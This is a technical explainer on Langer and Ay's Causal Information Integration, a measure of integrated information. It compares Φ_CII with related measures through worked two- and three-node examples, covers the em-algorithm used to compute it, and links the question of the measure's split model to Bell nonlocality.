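# Causal Information Integration: Langer and Ay's Measure of Integrated Information

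## Measuring integration by comparing a system with a split version of it

Causal Information Integration, written Φ_CII, measures how strongly the parts of a system influence one another from one moment to the next. Carlotta Langer and Nihat Ay, mathematicians at the Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences in Leipzig, proposed it in *Complexity as Causal Information Integration* (2020). It belongs to a family of measures that calculate the distance between a system and the most similar system in which the parts do not influence each other. The measures differ in which comparison systems they allow.

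The family grew out of integrated information theory (IIT), in which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi identifies a system's consciousness with the integrated information, Φ, of its causal structure. Balduzzi and Tononi (2008), in *Integrated Information in Discrete Dynamical Systems*, explain the starting idea with a digital camera. Its sensor has a million photodiodes, each either on or off, so it can enter 2^1,000,000 states, and by a plain count each picture yields a million bits of information. But no photodiode affects any other, so the camera would work just as well if someone cut the chip into a million pieces, while a brain would not if its connections were cut. Integrated information is the information that a system generates as a whole, beyond what its parts generate on their own, and the camera has none. Later versions of IIT add a great deal to this, but Langer and Ay keep to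 the statistical core and measure how much a system changes when the influences between its parts are removed.

### One step of a system

The system has n nodes, each with a finite number of states. X = (X1, …, Xn) stands for the states of the nodes at one time step and Y = (Y1, …, Yn) for their states at the next. Langer and Ay assume that the system is a Markov process, meaning that its next state depends on the past only through the present, and that it is stationary, meaning that the probabilities of its states stay the same over time. Under these assumptions, the joint distribution P(x, y) for a single step fully describes the process. Langer and Ay also assume that every combination of states has positive probability. The noiseless examples below are limiting cases of such systems.

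In the full system, an arrow runs from every Xi to every Yj. The arrow from Xi to Yi represents a node's influence on its own future. An arrow from Xi to Yj, where i ≠ j, represents a causal cross-connection, which integrates information. The measure should capture only the strength of these cross-connections.

Three quantities from information theory do the work. Entropy is the average uncertainty about a variable:

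H(Y) = − Σ P(y) log₂ P(y)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The conditional entropy H(Y|X) is the uncertainty about Y that remains, on average, for someone who knows X. Mutual information is the difference between the two, that is, how much the present tells about the next state:

I(X;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|X)

The third quantity, the Kullback–Leibler or KL divergence, compares two distributions. It measures how badly Q approximates P:

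D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x, y) log₂ [P(x, y) / Q(x, y)]

The Kullback–Leibler divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise. If the true system always moves from a given state to one particular next state, and Q gives that next state a probability of one quarter, the transition contributes log₂ 4, or 2 bits, to the average.

The general recipe is now short. Choose a split model M, a set of probability distributions that stand for a system without causal cross-connections. Then search M for the distribution closest to the real one:

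Φ_M = the smallest value of D(P‖Q) over all Q in M

Ay introduced this construction in 2001 as a measure of complexity, independently of IIT. Oizumi, Tsuchiya and Amari (2015), in *A unified framework for information integration based on information geometry*, interpret the result as the information lost by disconnecting the parts. If one split model contains another, the larger one gives an equal or smaller value for integration, because the search has more candidates to choose from.

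Graphs help in choosing M. Each variable is a point in the graph, and if a set of points separates two others, those two variables are independent given the variables in the set. In Judea Pearl's theory of causality, people's judgments about such independences are by-products of the causal relations they have stored, which is a reason to represent those relations directly in a graph. Langer and Ay conclude that a measure of causal influence should use a split model that has a graph, because only a graph shows which influences the split removes and which it keeps.

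### Two requirements for a split model

Oizumi and colleagues, in that work and in a later one, set two conditions on any measure of this type. The first, the Markov condition, is meant to guarantee that the cross-connections are really gone. It requires that for someone who knows the present states of all nodes except node i, learning the state of node i adds nothing about the next state of a different node j. Applied to every pair of nodes, this comes down to a simpler statement:

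Q(Yj | X) = Q(Yj | Xj)

Each node's next state depends on the present only through that node's own state. Langer and Ay prove this in an appendix. With three nodes, the distribution of Y1 does not change with X2 when the other nodes are fixed, and it does not change with X3 either, so it can only depend on X1. This argument relies on the assumption of positive probabilities. If X2 and X3 were always equal, Y1 could copy their shared value and still meet both conditions, because fixing one would also fix the other.

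The second condition, the mutual information bound, is that Φ_M must never exceed I(X;Y). Mutual information is also a measure of the same type. Its split model, M_I, contains every distribution in which X and Y are independent, so it has no arrows between the two time steps, not even from a node to itself. Amari, Tsuchiya and Oizumi (2017), in *Geometry of Information Integration*, consider the bound natural because removing the transmission between parts should not destroy more information than the total that passes from one step to the next.

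Langer and Ay prefer a slightly stronger version, in which the split model must contain M_I. The bound then follows from the rule about larger models. They argue that a system whose next state is independent of its present state carries no information across time, so any sensible measure should be zero for it. A measure is zero for every such system exactly when its split model contains M_I.

### Three earlier measures

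The oldest of the three is Φ_SI, or stochastic interaction, from Ay's 2001 work. Its split model consists of the distributions in which every node updates alone, looking only at itself:

Q(Y | X) = Q(Y1 | X1) · Q(Y2 | X2) · … · Q(Yn | Xn)

The closest distribution of this form keeps P(x) and takes each factor P(yi | xi) from the real system. Putting it into the KL divergence gives a closed formula:

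Φ_SI = Σ H(Yi | Xi) − H(Y | X)

Suppose the present states of two nodes are independent fair coin tosses. If each node keeps its own state, like a photodiode in the camera, all the entropies in the formula are zero and so is Φ_SI, even though I(X;Y) is 2 bits. If each node instead copies the other's state, its own present state gives no information about its next state, so each H(Yi | Xi) is 1 bit. H(Y | X) is still zero, so Φ_SI is 2 bits.

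Φ_SI meets the Markov condition but can exceed the mutual information bound. Suppose that at each step, a new outside coin toss sets both nodes to heads or both to tails. The current state then gives no information about the next, so I(X;Y) = 0, yet Φ_SI = 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 bit. This is because the split model allows no correlation between the nodes' next states once X is fixed, so the measure counts their agreement as integration, whatever its source.

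Shun-ichi Amari's remedy, in his 2016 book *Information Geometry and Its Applications*, was to put a direct link between the next states into the split model. The result is Φ_G, geometric integrated information, and its split model contains the distributions of the form

Q(x, y) = f(x) · g(y) · h1(x1, y1) · … · hn(xn, yn)

The new factor g(y) can represent any correlation among the next states. For two binary nodes, Amari and colleagues count ten free parameters in the full system, leaving aside interactions of three or more variables. The split model of Φ_SI sets the parameters for the two cross-connections and the link between Y1 and Y2 to zero. The split model of Φ_G sets only the cross-connection parameters to zero. This model contains M_I, so the bound holds, and Φ_G is correctly zero in the coin-toss system. Φ_G has no closed formula, but a standard iterative procedure finds the closest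 distribution.

The new link also creates an indirect path from X1 to Y2 through Y1. X1 can therefore carry information about Y2 even when X2 is known, which violates the Markov condition. Amari and colleagues give an example with two nodes that follow a linear rule with Gaussian noise. In the closest system that the split model of Φ_G allows, the weights from each node to the other are not zero, so the comparison system still contains part of the influence that the measure was supposed to remove.

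Oizumi and colleagues defined their split model as the set of all distributions that meet the Markov condition. They also called their measure Φ_G, but Langer and Ay renamed it Φ_CIS, for "conditional independence statements", and kept Φ_G for Amari's. As with Φ_SI, each node's next state must depend on that node alone, but the next states no longer have to be independent of one another given X. The split model includes the distributions in which X and Y are independent, so Φ_CIS also meets the mutual information bound. Because this split model is the largest one that the Markov condition permits, no measure that meets the condition can give a lower value. For Gaussian systems, Φ_CIS has a closed formula, half the logarithm of the ratio of the split system's prediction error to the full system's. For discrete systems, the minimum has to be found by numerical search.

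Amari and colleagues considered Φ_CIS the best candidate of the measures they compared, and it is hard to fault on the two requirements. Langer and Ay object that its split model cannot, in general, be represented by a graph. With two nodes, for example, the graph would have to allow some correlation between Y1 and Y2 given X. A direct edge between them, in either direction, opens a path from one node's present to the other node's future, which breaks the Markov condition. Without the edge, the model is the same as that of Φ_SI. The split model of Φ_CIS therefore specifies independences but not what produces the remaining correlations. This is less of a defect for Oizumi and colleagues, who use "causal" in a purely statistical sense, for dependence across time inferred from observation. It is a serious one for anyone who follows Pearl, because the closest "split" distribution may have come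 about through a mechanism that does not belong in the comparison.

### The dispute over the mutual information bound

All of this assumes the bound, which not everyone accepts. Amari's argument for it rests on systems like the one with the outside coin toss. No real system is sealed off from its environment, and something outside can act on several nodes at once, so that their next states agree even when there is no cross-connection between them. Integrated information is supposed to be internal to the system, so a measure that gives the coin-toss system 1 bit wrongly counts the environment's influence as integration.

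The opposing case comes from Kanwal, Grochow and Ay (2017), in *Comparing Information-Theoretic Measures of Complexity in Boltzmann Machines*. A Boltzmann machine is a network in which every node takes the value +1 or −1 with a probability that depends on a weighted sum of all the nodes' present states. They computed several measures on networks of five nodes. With random weights between 0 and 1, averaged over 100 trials, mutual information stayed above both Φ_SI and Φ_G. When they also allowed negative weights, Φ_SI frequently exceeded mutual information. Because nothing outside a Boltzmann machine acts on it, Φ_SI could not have been measuring the influence of an environment in these networks.

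The definitions show when this happens. Subtracting one formula from the other gives

Φ_SI − I(X;Y) = [Σ H(Yi) − H(Y)] − Σ I(Xi;Yi)

The bracket is the total correlation among the next states, and the last sum adds up the information each node's present state provides about its own next state. Φ_SI violates the bound whenever the total correlation is larger than this sum. Cross-connections and an outside coin can both produce this correlation, and the formula does not distinguish between them.

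An example from Oizumi and colleagues, simple enough to work out by hand, illustrates the point. Two nodes start in independent random states, and at the next step both take the value 1 if their present states differed and 0 if they were the same. (This system is not stationary, but the measures need only the one step.) The two next states always agree, as in the coin-toss system, but here the nodes themselves cause all of the agreement. Φ_SI is 1 + 1 − 0 = 2 bits, while I(X;Y) is 1 bit. Oizumi and colleagues used the example against a different measure, which adds up the separate influences between nodes. Each node gives the other 1 bit, and they rejected the measure because the sum, 2 bits, is more than the total. But one could equally read the example as evidence against the bound, since both influences are real, even though they carry the same bit. That bit counts once if the measure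 is meant to capture the information that survives into the next step, and twice if it is meant to capture the strength of the influences, and the two sides have slightly different quantities in mind.

Kanwal and colleagues trace the problem to the link between the next states. A Boltzmann machine has no outside influence for that link to represent, so Φ_G ought to equal Φ_SI, but it generally doesn't. In the closest split distribution, the link represents part of the effect of the cross-connections as "same-time interactions", which makes Φ_G too low. The same link is present in M_I, where the distribution of Y is unrestricted, so mutual information also misses some of the internal influence. This makes it a doubtful upper bound for a measure that is supposed to capture all of that influence. They also question whether internal and external influences can be told apart at all.

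A comparison system can meet the Markov condition and still hide some of the integration. In the earlier example, two nodes take over each other's state, and Φ_SI is 2 bits. Suppose that in the comparison system one shared coin toss decides whether both nodes keep their states or both reverse them. Each next state is then a fair coin toss whatever X is, so the Markov condition holds. The comparison system also produces the correct pair of next states half the time, because keeping works when the two states are equal and reversing works when they differ. A probability of one half corresponds to a difference of 1 bit from the real system. No distribution that meets the Markov condition does better, so Φ_CIS is 1 bit. The measure therefore misses half of the exchange, because the imagined coin toss accounts for it even though the exchange is wholly internal.

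Ay co-wrote both that objection and, three years later, the reply to it. Langer and Ay grant that mutual information does not measure all internal influence. They defend the weaker claim that the split model should contain M_I, so that systems with no flow across time get zero, and only where an unknown outside influence may be present. Without such an influence, they regard Φ_SI as a reasonable choice regardless of the bound. In her doctoral thesis, *Information Integration in Embodied Systems*, Langer (2024) says more bluntly that the bound is unreasonable if there are no unknown influences on the system, but that there are good arguments for it if there are.

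This seems right, as the coin-toss system shows. If nothing outside the system acts on the nodes, each node updates independently given X, so a system whose next states agree but don't depend on the present cannot occur. The example that made the bound look necessary then no longer applies. If something outside may be acting, such a system is possible, and Φ_SI will give the wrong value for it. So the choice of measure depends on what the analyst knows about the environment, which can't be determined from the distribution P(x, y) alone.

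For the second case, where an outside influence is possible but unobserved, Langer and Ay wanted a split model that meets both requirements and also has a graph. They proposed representing the environment as a separate hidden variable that may act on all of the next states, instead of as a link between those states.

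## The definition of Causal Information Integration and how it is computed

The hidden variable W stands for everything outside the system that might act on several nodes at once. Langer and Ay give W some number m of possible states and assume that it is independent of X, so the system's present state carries no information about it. In the split system, a node's next state depends only on the node's own present state and on W:

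Q(x, y, w) = Q(x) · Q(w) · Q(y1 | x1, w) · … · Q(yn | xn, w)

Since nobody observes W, the comparison with the real system can only use x and y. Adding up the probabilities over all states of W leaves

Q(x, y) = Q(x) · Σ_w Q(w) · Q(y1 | x1, w) · … · Q(yn | xn, w)

For each value of w, the product describes a system whose nodes update alone, as in the split model of Φ_SI. The sum mixes these systems in the proportions Q(w). This amounts to drawing a set of update rules at random at every step, one for each node, independently of the system's present state. W can therefore both push the nodes towards a particular state and change how a node responds to its own state, as the shared coin toss does when it decides whether two nodes keep or reverse their states.

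An analyst usually has no idea how many states the environment has, so Langer and Ay combine the distributions of this form for every m. They also add the limits, meaning every distribution that such mixtures can approximate as closely as one likes. The result is the split model M_CII, and the measure follows from the general recipe:

Φ_CII = the smallest value of D(P‖Q) over all Q in M_CII

### Checking the two requirements

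To check the Markov condition, take one node i and add up the probabilities over the next states of all the others. Each of their factors sums to 1 and drops out:

Q(yi | x) = Σ_w Q(w) · Q(yi | xi, w)

The right-hand side contains xi but no other part of x, as the condition requires. This step relies on W being independent of X. Otherwise the weights would be Q(w | x), and the right-hand side would depend on the other nodes' present states through W. Taking limits preserves the independence, so the condition holds for the whole split model.

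The graph also shows why W avoids the indirect path that Amari's link opened. Arrows run from W to both next states, but no arrow leaves Y1, so the influence of X1 ends at Y1. W can make the two next states correlated without either influencing the other.

For the mutual information bound, M_CII has to contain every distribution in which X and Y are independent. Such a distribution can have any Q(y) at all, so the question is whether W can produce any pattern of next states without help from X. Suppose the nodes ignore their own states and respond only to W:

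Q(y) = Σ_w Q(w) · Q(y1 | w) · … · Q(yn | w)

If W has one state for each pattern y, and each state sets the nodes to that pattern, the weights Q(w) can reproduce any Q(y). For three binary nodes this takes eight states. Langer and Ay use a stronger theorem from Guido Montúfar's doctoral thesis, which shows that for n nodes with q states each, where q is a power of a prime number, q^(n−1) states of W are enough to approximate any distribution. Three binary nodes therefore need only four. So Φ_CII satisfies the bound, and it is zero for the system in which an outside coin toss sets both nodes.

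Langer and Ay prove that no arrangement of hidden variables, however complicated, meets the Markov condition and yields a split model that allows everything the single W allows and more. They do this by going through the positions that a hidden variable could take. One that acts on several present states changes nothing, since Q(x) is already unrestricted. One that acts on both X1 and Y2 makes the two dependent even given X2, which violates the Markov condition.

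Because the split model has a graph, one can also say exactly when Φ_CII is zero. It is zero if and only if some outside influence, or a sequence of outside influences with more and more states, reproduces the observed transitions as closely as one likes without any cross-connections. Even when Φ_CII is zero, this explanation of the transitions may be wrong.

### If the outside influence is known

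Sometimes the analyst can observe W. There is then no need to sum over it, and the comparison can use the full distribution P(x, y, w). The closest split system keeps P(x), P(w) and every P(yi | xi, w) from the real one, which gives Langer and Ay's second measure, the ground truth integrated information:

Φ_T = Σ I(Yi; X₋ᵢ | Xi, W)

X₋ᵢ stands for the present states of all nodes except i. Each term is a conditional mutual information, which measures how much information the other nodes' present states provide about node i's next state when node i's own present state and the outside influence W are already known. The sum adds up the information flowing into each node from the others. If W has no effect, it drops out of the formula and Φ_T equals Φ_SI.

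Because W is independent of X, each term splits into two parts:

I(Yi; X₋ᵢ | Xi, W) = I(Yi; X₋ᵢ | Xi) + I(W; X₋ᵢ | Yi, Xi)

An observer who sees only the system can measure the first part, but the second part requires knowledge of W. For example, let W be a fair coin toss, and let node 1's next state, Y1, be X2 XOR W, which is 0 if X2 and W are equal and 1 if they differ. Node 2 takes a new random value at each step. To anyone who does not see W, node 1 also looks random whatever the present state is, so both I(X;Y) and Φ_CII are zero. Someone who sees W can work out X2 from Y1, and Φ_T is 1 bit. Φ_T can therefore exceed the mutual information bound, which Langer accepts because Φ_T leaves no influence unknown.

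Φ_CII is never larger than Φ_T. Φ_T is the KL divergence between the real distribution P(x, y, w) and the closest split distribution Q(x, y, w). Summing W out of both distributions merges outcomes, which can lower the divergence but never raise it. The summed version of Q belongs to M_CII, so Φ_CII, the smallest divergence in M_CII, is at most Φ_T. Allowing W to have more states than it really has can only lower Φ_CII further.

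Langer adds that the two measures are equal only when both are zero. This is a mistake, as a one-way connection shows. Let node 1 take a random value at each step while node 2 copies node 1's present state. Φ_T is 1 bit. Any split system that meets the Markov condition has to predict Y2 from X2 alone, which is no better than guessing, so Φ_CII is also 1 bit. (Her proof requires a certain ratio to be the same for all transitions, but it only has to be the same for all values of w within each transition.)

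Langer and Ay's full rule for choosing a measure is to use Φ_SI if nothing outside acts on the system, Φ_T if something does and the analyst can observe it, and Φ_CII if there may be an unobserved outside influence.

Known influences are easiest to find in simulations, where the programmer controls everything that reaches the system. In *Integrated Information in the Active Inference Framework*, Langer, van Oostrum and Ay (2024) applied Φ_T to simulated agents that learn to move around a racetrack without touching the walls. Each agent has an internal model of its surroundings with two, three or four binary nodes. These nodes serve as X, and the agent's action serves as W. They trained 1,000 agents of each size for 50,000 steps and compared Φ_T with the agents' free energy, which is high when an agent's model gave a low probability to what it then observed. Agents with a higher Φ_T tended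 to have a lower free energy, and the relationship grew stronger with the number of nodes. However, this setup fits the original definition only loosely, because W is supposed to be independent of X, and an agent chooses its actions according to its beliefs about these same internal states.

### Two nodes that swap their states

The rule matters because Φ_CII can be too low when nothing outside acts on the system. The clearest example is the earlier pair of nodes, which start as independent fair coin tosses and then swap states, so that Y1 = X2 and Y2 = X1.

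Four of the measures equal 2 bits for this system. The present state determines the next one completely, and the next one has an entropy of 2 bits, so I(X;Y) is 2 bits. Φ_SI is also 2 bits, and Φ_T equals it because nothing outside acts on the nodes. For Φ_G, the closest split distribution has to match the real probabilities of x, of y and of each pair (xi, yi). Each node's next state is unrelated to its own present state, so the uniform distribution over all sixteen combinations matches all of these. Given the present state, it assigns the correct next state a probability of one quarter, so Φ_G is also 2 bits.

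For Φ_CII, W can be the shared coin toss that already brought Φ_CIS down to 1 bit, with the rule Yi = Xi XOR W for each node:

| Present state | Next state in the swap | Split system, W = 0 | Split system, W = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 00 | 00 | 11 |
| 01 | 10 | 01 | 10 |
| 10 | 01 | 10 | 01 |
| 11 | 11 | 11 | 00 |

In every row, exactly one of the two values of W leads to the correct next state, so that state has probability one half and the divergence is again 1 bit.

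No other split system does better. To get the whole next state right, a system must at least get Y1 right, so

Q(correct | x) ≤ Q(Y1 = x2 | x1)

By the Markov condition, the probability on the right depends only on x1. If x1 is 0, the correct value of Y1 is 0 in one of the two possible cases and 1 in the other. The probabilities that the split system gives to these two values add up to 1, and the same is true if x1 is 1. The average of Q(correct | x) over the four starting states is therefore at most one half. The divergence is the average of log₂ [1/Q(correct | x)]. Because this function is convex, the divergence is lowest when all four probabilities equal one half, so Φ_CII, like Φ_CIS, is exactly 1 bit.

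The difference between Φ_SI and Φ_CII depends on how the nodes are connected. Suppose n nodes form a ring and each copies its neighbour, so that Φ_SI is n bits. For any fixed set of update rules, the state of one node determines what the others must be for the rules to give the right result, so the rules are right for at most two of the 2^n starting states. By the same averaging argument, Φ_CII is at least n − 1 bits. A W that reverses a random even-sized set of nodes reaches this bound. Φ_CII is therefore only 1 bit less than Φ_SI for a ring, however large, but in a network of separate swapping pairs it is 1 bit less for each pair, which is half of Φ_SI.

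### Finding the closest split system

Φ_CII has no closed formula. Langer and Ay calculate it with the em-algorithm, which Imre Csiszár and Gábor Tusnády proposed in 1984. In this case, the em-algorithm is equivalent to the expectation-maximization algorithm that statisticians use for data with missing variables. The analyst first chooses a number of states for W.

The algorithm alternates between two sets of distributions over x, y and w. The first set contains every distribution that agrees with the real system about x and y, with no constraint on w. The second contains the split systems with W still included. The smallest divergence between the two sets is the value of Φ_CII for the chosen number of states. The divergence over all three variables is the sum of a part for x and y and a part for w given x and y. Because the first set leaves w free, the part for w can always be made zero,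 which leaves only the part for x and y to minimize.

The search starts from a random split system Q₀ and repeats two steps. The first, the e-projection, finds the closest distribution in the first set:

Pₖ₊₁(x, y, w) = P(x, y) · Qₖ(w | x, y)

It keeps the real transitions and fills in how probable each value of w would be for each of them if the current split system were true. The second step, the m-projection, finds the closest split system to the result:

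Qₖ₊₁(x, y, w) = P(x) · Pₖ₊₁(w) · Pₖ₊₁(y1 | x1, w) · … · Pₖ₊₁(yn | xn, w)

It takes each node's new update rule from the filled-in distribution and discards whatever else connected the nodes. Each step chooses the best member of one set while the other distribution stays fixed. Since keeping the old member was always an option, the divergence can never rise:

D(Pₖ‖Qₖ) ≥ D(Pₖ₊₁‖Qₖ) ≥ D(Pₖ₊₁‖Qₖ₊₁)

For the swap, suppose W is a fair coin toss, and in the first guess each node keeps its state with probability 0.75 if W is 0 and reverses it with probability 0.75 if W is 1. The correct next state has a probability of 5/16, and the divergence is 1.68 bits. In a transition from 00 to 00, both nodes keep their states, which is nine times as probable under W = 0 as under W = 1. The e-projection therefore gives W = 0 a probability of 0.9 for this transition, and the m-projection raises the nodes' probability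 of keeping their states under W = 0 from 0.75 to 0.9. The divergence falls to 1.29 bits after this round, 1.04 after the second and 1.00 after the third.

If the first guess is 0.5 instead of 0.75, the algorithm makes no progress. W is then independent of x and y, so the e-projection gets no information about W from them, and the m-projection returns the same system, with a divergence of 2 bits. In general, whenever W starts out independent of x and y, the algorithm stops at the closest split system of Φ_SI and returns the value of Φ_SI. It can also stop too early elsewhere, because it is only guaranteed to reach a local minimum, a point that no small change improves.

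Langer and Ay therefore run the algorithm many times from random starting points and keep the lowest result. They used 100 starts for each value in a two-node network and ten in a five-node network. Every run ends at a member of the split model, so its divergence can be above the minimum but never below it. A search that misses the minimum therefore overestimates Φ_CII. Φ_CII itself understates a system's integration when it allows for a hidden influence that does not exist. In the five-node network, they also tried 2, 4, 8 and 16 states for W. More states gave lower values and smaller gaps between the local minima.

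Giving W more states does not always lower the result in practice. In a later test on two nodes with a two-state outside influence, Langer found that with strong connections, runs with two or four states for W mostly ended lower than runs with more. The true minimum cannot rise as states are added, because the larger model includes the smaller. She therefore tried starting each larger search from the result of the smaller one. Splitting every state of W at random, without regard to x and y, guarantees that the result never gets worse, but the search often stayed stuck. Adding new states with a small weight worked better, as did random splits that also depended on x and y, although neither comes with that guarantee. The weight of a new state can't start at zero, because both projections would leave it there. For applications, Langer recommends choosing a manageable number of states for W and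 reporting Φ_CII for that number.

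## How Causal Information Integration differs from the earlier measures

### The order of the measures

A larger split model gives an equal or lower value, so the order of the measures follows from which split models contain which. The split systems in which W has only one state are exactly those of Φ_SI, so M_CII contains the split model of Φ_SI. It also contains M_I. All of its members meet the Markov condition, so it lies inside the split model of Φ_CIS. For every system, therefore,

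Φ_CIS ≤ Φ_CII ≤ Φ_SI and Φ_CII ≤ I(X;Y)

Φ_G never exceeds Φ_SI or I(X;Y), because its split model contains theirs, but it can be above or below Φ_CII. When two nodes swap their states, Φ_G is 2 bits and Φ_CII is 1. For the opposite case, suppose two nodes start as independent fair coin tosses, then node 1 keeps its state and node 2 copies node 1. Φ_CIS, Φ_CII and Φ_SI are all 1 bit, because X2 doesn't help predict Y2. Φ_G is zero, even though node 1 fully determines node 2's next state, because its split model can reproduce the transitions exactly by letting Y1 follow X1 and Y2 follow Y1 through the link between the next states.

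The inequalities leave open whether Φ_CIS and Φ_CII ever differ. If they were always equal, the hidden influence would give Φ_CIS the graph it lacks, and Φ_CII would not be a new measure. This is plausible because W can produce any pattern of next states when the nodes ignore their own present states. But Langer and Ay conjecture, on numerical evidence, that M_CII is strictly smaller than the split model of Φ_CIS. Some distributions would then meet the Markov condition, but no hidden influence could even approximate them.

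### Tests on small networks

They compared the measures on Ising models, which work like the Boltzmann machines described earlier. Node j's next state has the probability

P(yj | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2β Σᵢ vᵢⱼ xᵢ yj))

where vᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection from node i to node j. The number β sets the strength of all the connections together. Near β = 0 the next states are almost independent coin tosses, and for large β they are almost fully determined by x. For each β, Langer and Ay started from a random distribution and applied the update until it settled into the stationary one, which always exists and is unique. Nothing outside acts on these networks, so Φ_SI equals Φ_T and gives the full strength of the cross-connections.

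In the smallest network, with two nodes and weights between −0.24 and 0.39, every measure stayed below I(X;Y). Langer and Ay tried 2, 3, 4, 36 and 92 states for W and treated differences below 0.0000005 as zero. For β from about 15 to 25, Φ_CII remained above Φ_CIS even with 92 states. The gap was easier to see with three nodes. There, Φ_G also began to fall at about β = 1.1, while I(X;Y), Φ_SI and Φ_CII were still rising. With five nodes, Φ_SI exceeded I(X;Y), as it had in the Boltzmann machines. Langer and Ay left Φ_CIS out of the five-node comparison because their numerical method took too long for more than three nodes.

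Such a gap is weak evidence for the conjecture, because a local minimum or too few states of W can also produce one. Langer later repeated the three-node test with up to 4,096 states. The gap remained, but she granted that even 4,096 might be too few.

### The example behind the conjecture

Langer and Ay's main argument is an example with two nodes, in which Y2 takes a random value and then influences Y1:

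P(x, y) = P(x1) · P(x2) · P(y2) · P(y1 | x1, y2)

These distributions meet the Markov condition, because Y2 is independent of X and Y1 depends on X only through X1. Langer and Ay drew 500 of them at random and searched for the closest split system with a hidden influence, using 50 random starting points for each. The average divergence was about 0.15 whether W had 2, 3, 4, 8, 16 or 300 states, and no divergence was below 0.01. They concluded that the influence of Y2 on Y1 could not be purely external. They interpret it as a new internal influence arising within the second time step, a kind of influence that the processes they study exclude.

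But a hidden influence can reproduce every one of these distributions. Let W have the same distribution as Y2, let Y2 copy W, and let Y1 respond to W exactly as it responded to Y2:

Q(w) = P(y2 = w) and Q(y1 | x1, w) = P(y1 | x1, y2 = w)

Summing over w gives back P(x, y). The copying can be as close to perfect as needed, so assuming positive probabilities is not a problem. The true divergence is zero in all 500 cases, and two states of W are enough for binary nodes. The positive values must therefore come from the search or the program. The average hardly changes between 2 and 300 states, which points to the same conclusion, since a sound search should have done better with more states.

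The conjecture is true all the same, and two small systems are enough to show it. The calculations below can be checked by hand.

### A coin that masks an influence

Three nodes start as independent fair coin tosses, and a hidden fair coin R acts on the first two:

Y1 = R, Y2 = R XOR X3, Y3 = a separate coin toss

Node 2 copies node 3's state if R is 0 and reverses it if R is 1. The next states are again three independent fair coin flips, so the system is stationary.

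Node 3 influences node 2, and anyone who observes Y1 and Y2 together can work out X3, since Y1 XOR Y2 = X3. Φ_CIS is nevertheless zero. Taken alone, Y2 is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever X3 is, because R randomizes it, and the other two next states do not depend on X. Each node therefore meets the Markov condition, so the system belongs to the split model of Φ_CIS.

No split system with a hidden influence can do this. In such a system, Y1 depends only on X1 and W, Y2 depends only on X2 and W, and W is independent of X. The pair (Y1, Y2) is then independent of X3, so Y1 XOR Y2 = X3 holds with an average probability of exactly one half. By the convexity argument used for the swap, the divergence from any such system is at least 1 bit, so Φ_CII is at least 1 bit. Φ_T is exactly 1 bit, because X3 determines Y2 once R is known. Since Φ_CII cannot exceed Φ_T, it is also exactly 1 bit.

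This is a serious weakness of the Markov condition, which is supposed to guarantee that the cross-connections are gone. The condition applies to each next state separately, so it can miss an influence that shows up only when two next states are considered together. M_CII meets the stronger requirement that the joint next state of any group of nodes depends only on that group's present states. Even so, Φ_CII misses some masked influences. If Y1 were another random value instead of a copy of R, the key could not be recovered from the system, and Φ_CII would also be zero.

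### Two nodes and Bell's theorem

With only two nodes, there is no third whose state the pair could reveal, and the difference between the measures is subtler. Physicists have studied it since the 1960s. In a Bell experiment, a source sends one particle to each of two distant observers. Each observer chooses a measurement and records the result. Let X1 and X2 be the choices and Y1 and Y2 the results.

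*Bell nonlocality* (Brunner, Cavalcanti and colleagues, 2013) reviews the kinds of correlation that can appear between two observers' results. Correlations are local if a shared hidden variable, independent of the observers' choices, can produce them when each result depends only on that variable and the observer's own choice. This is the definition of M_CII for two nodes, with W as the hidden variable. Correlations are no-signalling if neither observer's results, taken alone, depend on the other's choice. This is the Markov condition, and it means that the observers cannot use the correlations to send messages. Bell proved in 1964 that quantum mechanics predicts correlations that are no-signalling but not local, so the conjecture for two nodes follows from his theorem.

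*The Inflation Technique for Causal Inference with Latent Variables* (2016) credits Bell with first observing that conditional independences are not enough to determine whether a causal graph with hidden variables can produce a distribution. The strength of the correlations also matters. The split model of Φ_CIS is defined only by independences, so it does not limit that strength.

The extreme case is a system that physicists call a Popescu–Rohrlich box. Take two nodes in independent random states and a hidden fair coin R:

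Y1 = R, Y2 = R XOR (X1 AND X2)

The two nodes' next states differ if both nodes were in state 1 and agree otherwise. Each next state is a fair coin toss on its own, so Φ_CIS is zero.

To find Φ_CII, suppose first that W fixes how each node responds to 0 and to 1. The next states then have to agree for three of the four starting states and differ for the fourth. This is impossible because each response is used in two of the four comparisons, so the next states must differ in an even number of them. At least one starting state therefore gives the wrong result. Mixing different responses cannot raise the average fraction of correct results above three quarters, so the divergence is at least log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits.

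A suitable W reaches this value. W determines responses that are wrong for one of the four starting states, chosen at random, and right for the other three. Independently, with probability 1/2, it also reverses both next states. Each transition that has probability 1/2 in the real system then has probability 3/8 in the split system, so the value is log₂[(1/2)/(3/8)] = log₂(4/3).

Φ_T is 0.5 bits. If R is known, Y2 reveals X1 when X2 is 1 and nothing about it when X2 is 0. The values of all six quantities for the systems in this section, in bits, are:

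| System | Φ_CIS | Φ_CII | Φ_T | Φ_G | Φ_SI | I(X;Y) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two nodes swap states | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Node 1 keeps its state, node 2 copies it | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Three nodes, influence masked by a coin | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Popescu–Rohrlich box | 0 | 0.415 | 0.5 | 0.811 | 1 | 0.811 |

The box is not stationary if it starts from uniform states, though Langer and Ay note that their method also applies to nonstationary systems. It eventually settles into a distribution in which the states 00 and 11 have probability 1/3 each and the other two have probability 1/6 each. Φ_CIS is still zero there, and Φ_CII is exactly 1/3 bit. The closest split system follows the box's rule every time from 00 and 11, and half the time from 01 and 10. The agreement is still too strong for any hidden influence to produce even if fair coin tosses replace both next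 states, as long as this happens in fewer than half of all steps.

For two binary nodes, Φ_CII exceeds Φ_CIS by at most log₂(4/3) ≈ 0.415 bits, which is the gap in the box. According to Brunner and colleagues, every no-signalling distribution of this size is a mixture of 16 deterministic responses and 8 versions of the box. Replacing each box in the closest system that Φ_CIS allows with the W-driven imitation above reduces the probability of any transition by at most a quarter, so the divergence rises by at most log₂(4/3). This limit does not hold for three nodes, as the masked influence shows.

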